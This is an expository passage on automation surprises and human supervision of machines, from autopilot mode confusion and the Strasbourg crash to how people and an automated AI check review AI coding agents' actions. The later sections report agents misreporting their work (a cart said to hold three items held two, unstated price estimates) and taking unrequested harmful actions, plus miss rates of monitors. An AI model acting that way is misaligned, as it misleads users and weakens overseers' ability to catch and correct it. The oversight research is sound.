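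The silent button is a mild automation surprise, in which the machine does something its operator did not expect. Asaf Degani had a more dangerous one in his car. On a rainy night he set the cruise control to 40 miles an hour in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, drove at 60 for about 10 miles, and forgot that the cruise control was engaged. At his exit he took his foot off the pedal, expecting the car to stay slow for the bend at the end of the ramp. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control cut in. He lost control as the car sped into a junction, which was luckily empty.

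A driver can switch this cruise control on without engaging it, or engage it and then override it with the accelerator. In both states she controls the speed herself, the switches are in the same positions, and no light shows the difference. But when she lifts her foot, the car keeps slowing down in the first state and returns to the set speed in the second. Andre and Degani point out that even a driver who understands the system perfectly cannot tell which will happen unless she remembers what she did earlier. They argue that the display should make this memory unnecessary.

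Airliners have many more modes. According to Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005), researchers found that training material for the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 documented fewer than half of the rules for its modes. Modes with similar labels on the display could also produce very different flight paths. The display may highlight a mode change with a green box, but pilots missed 30 to 40 per cent of these changes in Boeing research cited by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008).

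### The altitude capture on the MD-88

An incident in a NASA study shows how a pilot's understanding of the autopilot can go wrong within seconds. In the study, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 airliner simulators. Everett Palmer of NASA reported the incident, and Rushby (2002) retells it in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

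The autopilot's pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs. In vertical-speed mode it climbs at a set number of feet per minute, and in airspeed mode at whatever rate keeps the airspeed constant. Neither mode ends the climb, so the pilot separately arms altitude capture, which sets the autopilot to end the climb at a chosen altitude. As the aircraft nears that altitude, the autopilot switches by itself to a levelling mode, which brings the aircraft smoothly to the altitude and holds it there.

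When the levelling mode starts, it also disarms the capture. This makes no difference if the pilot does nothing, because the levelling mode will still level the aircraft. But if the pilot selects a climbing mode during levelling, the capture is already off and the aircraft will climb without limit.

| Moment | Event | Pitch mode afterwards | Altitude capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 2,100 feet | The captain selects 5,000 feet and a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute | Vertical speed | Armed |
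| Passing 4,000 feet | The captain presses the airspeed button | Airspeed | Armed |
| 3 seconds later | The autopilot starts to level off by itself | Levelling | Off |
| 0.1 seconds later | The captain turns the vertical-speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute | Vertical speed | Off |
| Passing 5,000 feet | The aircraft keeps climbing | Vertical speed | Off |
| About 5,500 feet | The aircraft levels off after the captain presses altitude hold | Hold | Off |

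As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The altitude capture had armed, but the autopilot disarmed it while levelling off, and the captain cancelled the levelling when he turned the wheel. He still believed that an armed capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude, so he concluded that it had never armed. In a real flight, the extra 500 feet could have taken the aircraft into airspace assigned to another.

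After the captain turned the wheel, the only sign of trouble was a blank window where the letters "ALT" had been. He could not have read the display in the tenth of a second between the autopilot's change of mode and his action. He then had about 14 seconds to notice the blank window, the time it takes to climb the remaining 900 feet or so at 4,000 feet a minute. But a missing label is easy to overlook, and he had no reason to check a setting he had made himself.

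### Searching for surprises by computer

A designer can look for such traps before anyone flies the aircraft. In *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*, Leveson and Palmer (1997) modelled the software's behaviour and searched the model for features that lead operators into mistakes, such as a mode change the operator did not command. They inspected a model of the MD-88 autopilot by hand and found the automatic switch to the levelling mode and its confusing effect on the capture.

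Rushby had a computer do the search. He described both the autopilot and a plausible pilot's understanding of it as sets of states with rules for moving between them. The imagined pilot believes that the pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs, that the capture controls whether the climb has a limit, and that an armed capture stays on until the aircraft reaches that limit or the pilot cancels it.

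Let A be true when the capture is armed, L when the autopilot is in the levelling mode, and P when the pilot believes that the aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude. The pilot's belief is correct as long as P = (A or L). The program, called Murφ, tries the possible sequences of events and stops when it finds one that breaks this equation. It found the MD-88 problem in 0.24 seconds:

| Event | A: capture armed | L: levelling | P: pilot expects a stop | Belief correct |
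|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the climb | No | No | No | Yes |
| The pilot arms the capture | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The aircraft nears the altitude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The pilot selects vertical speed | No | No | Yes | No |

Leveson and Palmer had suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft is holding the chosen altitude. When Rushby put this change into his model, the program found a new problem. A pilot who pressed altitude hold on the way up would now disarm the capture without knowing it. Rushby changed the rule so that altitude hold only suspended the capture, but the program found another mismatch. If the pilot pressed the capture button a second time during levelling, she would think she had cancelled the capture, but the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button during levelling. The program checked all seven states of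 the revised model and found no further mismatch.

Test pilots in a simulator behave more like ordinary pilots than Rushby's simple model does, but they can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Rushby therefore recommends computer searches in addition to simulator tests.

The same method can test a display. Rushby added a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the capture could flip at any moment, and a light that was on exactly when the capture was armed. If the pilot looked at the light before each action, the program found no action whose result would surprise her. However, the model treats looking and acting as a single step, so the autopilot cannot change mode between them. If the MD-88's captain had looked at such a light before turning the wheel, the autopilot could still have changed mode between the look and the turn. Modelling the two as separate steps would let the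 program search for this case.

Some displays don't show operators enough to predict what the machine will do, however closely they look. The cruise control had two states that looked identical but led to different results when the driver lifted her foot. A designer can search for such pairs by checking whether states that look the same respond differently to the same action. Rushby mentions that Degani and Michael Heymann found a situation in an autopilot then in use where the pilot could not accurately predict the results of certain actions.

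A clean result means only that the modelled machine never contradicts the modelled person. Rushby chose the pilot's beliefs because they seemed natural, and he did not know whether his description matched the real MD-88 autopilot. His model also leaves out the pilot's attention and any difficulty in recalling the right rule under pressure. As Campos and Harrison (2001) note, both this analysis and Leveson and Palmer's were retrospective and drew on experience from flight simulations, so they do not show how many unknown problems the method would catch. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, later combined the method with simulation to find surprises early in design.

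### The Strasbourg accident

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg hit a mountain about 10.5 nautical miles from the runway, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. According to RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, the plane had been descending at 3,300 feet a minute, when about 800 would have been normal.

The A320's autopilot let a crew set a descent by angle or by rate, depending on the mode selected. The same digits, 33, could mean a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, which suits an approach, or a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute. A pilot who correctly entered 33 for the angle but had rate mode selected would get a far steeper descent than he intended.

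According to the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the crew had planned to approach the runway from the other direction and then circle to land. Three departing aircraft would have delayed them, so they changed their plan, and the controller guided them by radar to the start of a different approach. They began the final descent while still trying to line up with the runway.

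Eighteen seconds before the impact, the aircraft was about 550 feet below the minimum altitude for its position. Two seconds later the captain said, "we'll have to watch it doesn't descend". The commission of investigation thought he might have been worried about the altitude but could not have known the rate of descent, since he did not react at once. The co-pilot then called out their position relative to the approach line, which probably drew the captain's attention back to steering. The aircraft hit the mountain at an angle of about 11 degrees, a second after an automatic voice called out a height of 200 feet. The autopilot was still engaged, and neither pilot had tried to stop the descent.

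The commission could not establish which mode or value the crew had selected. FlightGlobal reports that the accident destroyed the main flight data recorder, so the investigators relied on a maintenance recorder, the cockpit voice recorder and radar data. The official report adds that the A320 did not record the flight targets the crew selected or a number of autopilot modes.

Three explanations remained. In two of them, the crew misunderstood which descent mode was active or what the selected value meant. In the third, the crew selected everything correctly, but a fault in the control panel changed the value on its way to the autopilot. Investigators had confirmed three cases of such a fault, all in the same aircraft. The commission considered this cause very improbable, at about one in a million flying hours, but could not rule it out. In all three explanations, the crew did not notice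 that the aircraft was descending far too steeply.

The commission could not show that the layout of the controls and displays had caused the accident, or that the crew's presumed behaviour revealed a design fault. But it found that pilots made many errors of this type while training on the A320, and that the same errors persisted in service and had caused a few dangerous situations. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* quotes the commission's conclusion that the design of the autopilot's vertical controls "could have contributed" to the accident. This is a reasonable judgement about the design's risk, but it doesn't establish what happened on this flight.

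Other conditions made the error, whichever it was, harder to catch. The captain had flown about 160 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot about 60, and both had previously flown aircraft with 1960s technology. The commission cites research suggesting that pilots need about 800 hours on a new-generation aircraft to form a clear idea of what they do and don't know about it. According to Flight International, the airline had also chosen not to install a ground-proximity warning system because it produced many false alarms. The same article says the autopilot interface has since changed.

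### Whose error it is

After such accidents, people tend to blame either the pilots or the automation. Nadine Sarter and David Woods spent much of the 1990s studying how the two work together in the cockpit. They surveyed pilots, examined incidents from ordinary flights and watched crews in simulators. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) summarises the results mostly by paraphrasing pilots, training managers and designers, so it is a better guide to the kinds of problem that occur than to how often they occur. Pilots describing an incident asked what the automation was doing, why, what it would do next, or how they had got into a particular mode.

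Woods and Sarter found that crews generally did not discover a misunderstanding from the displays. In most cases they noticed only when the aircraft did something unexpected, such as flying through its target altitude, as the MD-88's captain did. By then there may be little time to recover. Surprises were most likely when three conditions came together:

- The machine acted without an immediately preceding command.
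- The operator's understanding of how it worked had gaps.
- The machine gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next.

The MD-88 incident met all three. Degani's cruise control engaged by itself without warning, which was a problem even for a driver who understood it.

Most of these surprises do no harm, because pilots learn to work around the automation. They warn one another about traps, follow set recipes and avoid certain functions when flying gets difficult. These workarounds also hide the problem from designers, who told Woods and Sarter that a system had "performed as designed" or that the people using it had behaved erratically. Training can help, but training managers said they had less time than the systems required. Some taught a few basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest while flying passengers.

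Operators also have the most work to do with the automation when they are already busy. When something goes wrong in flight, the crew has more to monitor, discuss and decide, and more instructions to give the machine. The Strasbourg crew had to set up a descent soon after changing their approach and while lining up with the runway.

Woods and Sarter conclude that these events are breakdowns in coordination between people and machine, and that neither "human error" nor "over-automation" explains them. This description is useful because it points to remedies for either the people or the machine, although it could fit almost any accident involving both a pilot and an autopilot. In Rushby's model of the MD-88, for example, changing when the capture disarms removes the surprise without changing the pilot's beliefs or the amount of automation. David Learmount, an aviation journalist, quotes a human-factors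 team that reached a similar view and called for "system solutions, not just point solutions".

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, argued in 1990 that the fault lay in poor feedback, not too much automation. On this view, removing functions from the machine is the wrong remedy if the problem is that the operator cannot see what they are doing. The cruise control example supports his argument, because a light showing that it was engaged would have distinguished the two states without removing any function.

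Better feedback does not solve every case, though. The MD-88's captain acted too soon after the mode change for any display to stop him, and Boeing's figures show that pilots miss many changes that the display highlights. The Strasbourg pilots had instruments showing their altitude, but they were concentrating on the approach line. Feedback has to reach a busy person in time and be clear enough to act on. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) lists four countermeasures to mode errors: improved feedback, a better understanding of the machine, features that force or block certain actions, and better coordination between person and machine.

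### Reading an AI agent's record

The mode display in a cockpit consists of a few short labels, but an AI agent's record of its work can contain pages of text and screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied whether people can find an agent's mistakes in such a record. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, and ran three studies with 12 participants each. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had experience with AI agents.

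In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could watch its work, take over the browser and read its record. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong result. In six cases, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

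A different kind of error occurred when one participant ordered a pizza with garlic puffs and fries. The agent's record listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two. Unlike an autopilot's mode label, which normally reflects the autopilot's actual state, an agent's record also describes the outside world and may describe it wrongly. Showing a user more of the record does not help if she never compares it with the browser.

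Participants found the full record long and repetitive, so in the second study the researchers tried three summaries of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants had to judge whether the agent's answer was right.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised (%) | Right answers accepted (%) | Average time per answer |
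|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39 | 92 | 6 min 31 s |
| Text with links | 52 | 83 | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65 | 100 | 8 min 45 s |

Participants did best with the specification but took longest. Each summary had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Participants' comments help explain the flowchart's poor result. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a step in a sensible plan can still be carried out badly, and a summary of the plan may not show this. However, participants also felt lost with the specification when it separated the facts from the order in which the agent had found them.

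The third study combined the specification with the full record. The new interface marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The counts in the following table follow from the paper's percentages and averages:

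| Measure | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers recognised, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Average time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after recognising a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

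Participants found errors faster with the new interface but did not find more of them. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers they might otherwise have rejected. With so few participants, even the gain in speed is uncertain (g = −0.65, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.54 to 0.12).

The effect on confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary record, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, and that doubt could have prompted them to check again. With the new interface, both were about equally sure. The increase in confidence after accepting a wrong answer was large (g = 0.85), but its confidence interval (0.01 to 1.88) only just excludes zero.

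The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so the interface displayed a tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. Ticks based on separate evidence, such as the contents of the shopping cart, might have a different effect, but the study did not test this.

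The list of assumptions was more promising. In the first study, the agent usually assumed that the family did not live in Washington state, where residents pay a different price, and only two participants noticed. A list can show users such an assumption without interrupting them with a question. In the later studies, participants praised these lists and sometimes used them to find errors. Some wanted to change an assumption and have the agent redo the work. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, which a record of completed actions can easily leave out.

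These results suggest that a clearer display does not necessarily make people better at catching an agent's mistakes. However, the study was small, and participants could search the web themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Several said they would put less effort into checking in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

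## Checking a machine that is usually right

Some people in the study of agents' records expected to check less carefully in everyday life, and they were probably right, judging by research on radar operators, pilots and programmers. But people fail to check a machine for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Suppose three programmers, Anna, Ben and Carla, each approve an agent's request to delete a branch that a colleague still needs. Anna has been reading such requests for two hours, and her attention has declined, as it would have if she had been watching a radar screen. Ben has just sat down, but he approves the request without reading it because the agent's last 300 requests were harmless. This is complacency, which means checking a machine less because it has seldom failed. Carla reads the request, which describes the branch as unused since the spring,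 and she believes this without looking at the branch's history. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of checking the evidence oneself.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of how people direct their attention. Both increase over time. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several things at once, and at the end of a shift. These three conditions often occur together.

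### Mackworth's clock test

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British air force operators missed German submarines on their airborne radar, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. He devised a test in which people watched a pointer move in steps around a clock-like dial and had to report its rare double steps. The test lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people found it hard to stay attentive for that long without making mistakes.

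*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed Mackworth's experiments. Mackworth found that people detected fewer signals after the first half hour, whether they were watching or listening for them. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging them to pay special attention had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes also made the decline much smaller.

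Researchers still disagree about what declines. A tired watcher may be worse at telling signals from non-signals, or may have become more reluctant to report a signal when in doubt. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by counting false alarms as well as correct detections. Its measure of sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that signals and non-signals make, divided by the spread of those impressions. If d′ falls, the watcher finds the two harder to tell apart. If she has only become more reluctant, d′ stays the same and she makes fewer correct detections and false alarms.

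Experiments disagree about whether d′, a measure of the watcher's sensitivity to signals, falls over time. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory showed people a flash every 3.5 seconds, asked them to pick out the slightly brighter ones, and found no fall in d′. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor asked people to detect brief pauses in a moving clock hand, and d′ fell steadily. Klein and Feltmate add a third possibility, that the watcher has looked away or is thinking about something else. She then reports nothing for a time, which researchers can easily mistake for reluctance to report combined with lower sensitivity.

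The frequency of signals also affects how many people detect. In another experiment in the review, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk varied from 2 to 36 per cent. People detected more of the larger disks when they were more common, but also raised more false alarms. So a person checking for something that almost never happens is likely to miss it, even if she could recognise it well.

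### Constant and changing reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which people, unlike Mackworth's watchers, had a machine to help them. The 40 participants flew a simple simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel themselves, while the computer monitored the gauges and corrected most of the faults. They had to catch the faults it missed.

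*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment of this kind with 24 adults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. The computer always dealt with 14 of them (87.5 per cent) for some participants and nine (56.25 per cent) for others. For the rest, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. The researchers had told all the participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

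In the first ten minutes, people did about equally well whether the automation's reliability was constant or changing. After that, the changing-reliability group caught significantly more of the faults the automation missed. After 40 minutes they were catching more than 80 per cent, while the other group's detection rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers turned the automatic correction off. The constant-reliability group then improved but did not catch up.

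Both groups had found faults equally well when they did the whole job by hand, so ability did not explain the difference. The number of faults left to them did not explain it either, since under constant reliability, people with seven missed faults to catch every ten minutes did no better than people with two. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that people would decide early how far to trust the machine and would stop questioning that decision while its behaviour stayed the same.

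In their 1993 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when people had only the gauges to watch. They then efficiently caught the faults that the automation missed, whether or not its reliability changed. Complacency in these experiments therefore arose when people divided their attention between tasks, as a programmer does when a permission prompt appears in the middle of other work.

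When a machine is reliable, it can also be hard to tell how badly its supervisor is checking. If the machine catches a share r of the faults and the person catches a share h of the rest, together they catch r + (1 − r)h. With r at 87.5 per cent, a person who catches 80 per cent of the rest raises the total to 97.5 per cent. With r at 99.9 per cent, the total is only a tenth of a percentage point higher with a perfect supervisor than with one who never looks. Anyone who judges supervisors by the total will see almost no difference between these two until the machine fails completely.

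The gauges in these experiments failed far more often than real aircraft systems do, and the participants in the 1992 report were not described as pilots. But in a 2005 simulation, experienced air traffic controllers also missed conflicts between aircraft after using a device that warned of them several minutes ahead. When the device failed near the end, considerably fewer controllers detected a conflict than when they worked by hand. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that both experts and novices show complacency and that simple practice does not overcome it. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that operators tend to underestimate the chance of error in systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use.

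### Missed events and wrong advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A person can miss a problem because the machine did not report it, or she can follow a report that is wrong. A writer who relies on a spelling checker makes the first error when she leaves in a misspelling that the program missed, and the second when she accepts its change to a word she had spelled correctly.

In one experiment, pilots received a false automated alert to shut down an engine, and all of them made the second error by shutting it down. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would only reduce an engine to idle after such an alert. People's statements about how they would respond to a machine's advice are therefore a poor guide to what they do.

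The psychologist Linda Skitka, who has studied automation bias since the 1990s, links it to a general tendency to take the path of least mental effort. If she is right, the bias should be strongest when the advice saves people the most work. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports something like this in medicine, where the bias seems to be strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. A clinician who accepts that advice has nothing more to do, and neither does a programmer who accepts an agent's description of a deletion as routine.

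According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, automation bias affects both individuals and teams, and training and instructions cannot prevent it. But some training has reduced it. One programme made people less likely to follow wrong advice but no better at noticing what the machine had missed. Another helped student pilots miss fewer events.

### Approving what an agent does

A user who gets a permission prompt is checking a machine that is nearly always right. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approved 93 per cent of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the share at 97 per cent. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

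These approval rates don't show how well people check. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who rejected every dangerous prompt and no others would approve 99.9 per cent. The rise from 93 to 97 per cent could mean that users had become more careless, that the agent had improved, or that the two figures cover different users. A plan also gives the user much more to disagree with than a single command does, since she may simply prefer another approach. Measuring whether people notice danger requires knowing which prompts are dangerous.

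Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring, and they worked in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it had no effect. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent.

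The company also gave the same commands to its automated check, in which a second AI model reviews an agent's actions before they run. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. The check blocked 937 of the commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic gives enough detail to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

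| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the check and the testers, the number stopped would have risen only from 937 to 943. The testers stopped about 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. The commands that the check missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise, so having an inattentive person review what it allows adds very little.

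The testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like declining attention, complacency or both, but the experiment cannot separate them. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the beginning.

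Even so, a rate of 17 per cent near the start means that most of the failure came before the testers had much time to get tired. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have assumed that nothing in a paid study could do real harm.

The main weakness of the test is that the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose. A programmer whose only copy of a month's work is at stake might read more carefully, although the pilots with the false engine alert did not do what they expected of themselves either. Sampling error is a minor concern by comparison, because with 1,053 people the margin of error on the 13.6 per cent is about two percentage points either way.

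### Evidence from real use

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety system had flagged these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had consented to the use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 stood for damage such as deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check.

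The gap is in the same direction as the planted-command results, but its size is hard to interpret because the comparison covers only flagged sessions. In a made-up example, each method lets through six serious incidents in the same number of sessions, but the safety system flags 100 manual sessions and 250 automated ones. The share of flagged sessions with serious incidents would then be 6.0 per cent for manual and 2.4 per cent for automated, although the two methods are equally safe. Users also chose how to approve actions, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A model did the grading, and it may have made mistakes that people would not.

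An earlier test used 52 real overeager actions, collected from sessions in which Anthropic employees had refused an action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The automated check missed 17 per cent of them, but the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. These actions were probably subtler than the planted commands, and the company has changed the check since, so the 17 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 11 per cent that the check missed in August.

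The March figures also show that catching more overeager actions would mean blocking more harmless ones. The check has a quick first stage that tends to block, and a second stage that rechecks whatever the first has flagged. The first stage alone missed only 6.6 per cent of overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless ones. With both stages, the check missed 17 per cent of overeager actions and blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless ones. An agent that takes 200 harmless actions a day would be blocked 17 times by the first stage alone, and less than once with both. Seventeen needless interruptions a day would bring back much of the clicking that the check was supposed to replace.

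Anthropic tested its own product and has a commercial interest in presenting it as safe. It says that people at its business customers who use the automated check complete about 25 per cent more proposed code changes. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that the check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points out that it let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

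A careful reader of prompts may still be better than the automated check. In March Anthropic called the check "arguably a regression" for people who manually review every action with care, and in August it still recommended personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. This is consistent with the test, which measured how people review a long series of prompts, a different task from examining one change to a live database. But the recommendation depends on the programmer examining the change, and nobody can tell from the approval whether she did.

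Many users had already stopped seeing most of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Without an automated check, these users would realistically have no check at all.

### One dangerous prompt in a thousand

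Consider a programmer who gets 200 prompts a day, of which one in 1,000 is dangerous. She meets a dangerous one every five working days. If she stops 13.6 per cent of them, like the testers, she catches about one in seven, or one every seven weeks. In a year of 230 working days she approves about 40 dangerous actions:

| Who checks | Share stopped (%) | Stopped in a year | Let through in a year |
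|---|---|---|---|
| Person, at the testers' average rate | 13.6 | 6 | 40 |
| Person, at the rate after 50 or more prompts | 5 | 2 | 44 |
| Automated check, at its rate for planted commands | 89 | 41 | 5 |
| Automated check, at its rate for real overeager actions | 83 | 38 | 8 |

The frequency of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and the real frequency depends on the agent and the work. If it were one in 10,000, all the yearly numbers would be a tenth as large, and the programmer would have even less practice at recognising danger.

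Her inattention may be reasonable. If careful reading takes ten seconds a prompt, she spends about 167 minutes on the 1,000 prompts that contain one dangerous action. In the earlier branch example, an unwanted deletion took 190 minutes to repair, so perfect checking would save her only 23 minutes a week. If the dangerous action would erase a company's customer records, the same reading is clearly worthwhile. But both actions appear in the same kind of prompt, so she can't tell which one she is approving without reading it.

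An automated check could screen the actions first and pass her only the ones it blocked. At the rates above, she would then have about one action a day to consider, with a roughly 18 per cent chance that it was dangerous. In the experiment with the disks, people detected more when targets were this common. But she would no longer see the actions the check let through, and would have to find any harm from them by watching the work itself.

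### How experienced users supervise

Many users move towards this way of working as they gain experience. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work that follows one message from the user.

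Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If people simply stopped paying attention as they came to trust an agent, they would not interrupt it more often, so the figures are some evidence against that view.

The evidence is indirect, however. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, on which everyone interrupts more, and people unhappy with the agent may have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of turns uninterrupted. Neither rate shows whether users interrupted when they needed to. A low rate can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from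 5.4 to 3.3 a session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The researchers could settle the question by planting mistakes in the work of an agent that runs without prompts and counting how many of those mistakes experienced users notice. The test with 1,053 people measured only whether they read prompts.

### Remedies

Breaks and feedback have been studied longest. They helped Mackworth's watchers, and a user could easily take a short break after every 50 prompts. But judging by the testers' results, rest could at most bring them from 5 per cent back to about 17 per cent. A notice telling people to read carefully would probably help even less, since urging had no effect on Mackworth's watchers.

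A larger change is to ask people for fewer and bigger decisions. The 39 per cent rejection rate for plans suggests that users think about them. Users also already seem to decide mostly at the level of plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. In a typical session, the user sent about four messages, and the agent took around ten actions after each. Reviewing every action in such a session would require up to 40 decisions, while reviewing the work once per message would require four.

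That study describes what people do and did not test a new form of approval. An agent can carry out a good plan badly, as happened in the study of agents' records, so something else must check the individual steps. The user must also understand the plan. In the same sessions, a model rated how well each user knew the subject of the task. When the work ran into trouble, 15 per cent of expert users still reached a result with clear evidence of success, compared with 4 per cent of novices. A novice's approval of a plan may be no better a check than a tester's approval of a command.

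Another proposal is to plant harmless test errors among the real prompts and tell users when they miss one. If two of a programmer's 200 daily prompts were tests, she would see ten tests for every real danger. After four weeks she would have seen 40 tests and, at the testers' rate, caught about five. She could then estimate how often she misses dangerous prompts, which she can't do from her approval rate.

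The older experiments give this idea only partial support. Feedback helped Mackworth's watchers, and people detected more targets when there were more to find. But in the experiment with the gauges, people checked no better when the machine missed seven faults every ten minutes than when it missed two, as long as the number stayed constant. Tests at a steady rate might therefore lose their effect, while irregular ones might keep people more alert. Tests could also make people refuse more harmless actions, just as more frequent disks led to more false alarms. Anthropic used planted commands to measure its testers but did not investigate whether feedback on those commands would improve checking.

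Recording one's own judgement before seeing the machine's is meant to reduce automation bias. The user writes down which old branches she expects the agent to list before she opens its list, so that any branch she did not expect stands out. If she reads the list first, she may rely on the agent's description of each branch instead of checking it herself. One experiment reduced automation bias by making people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability also gives people a reason to form their own judgement, but the experiment did not test recording that judgement first.

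A user who writes down her own answer may still be wrong, and if she knows less than the agent, she may then overrule it when she should not, like the people who judged hotel reviews. At 30 seconds a prompt, the procedure would also take the programmer 100 minutes a day, so she could use it for a plan or for a deletion on a shared server, but hardly for every command.

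## Stepping in before the harm is done

A person who notices a machine's mistake still has to understand what is wrong, decide what to do and do it, and the machine then needs time to respond. Let n, u, d, a and r be the times for noticing, understanding, deciding, acting and the machine's response, and let T be the time between the first sign of trouble and harm that nobody can undo. The person succeeds only if

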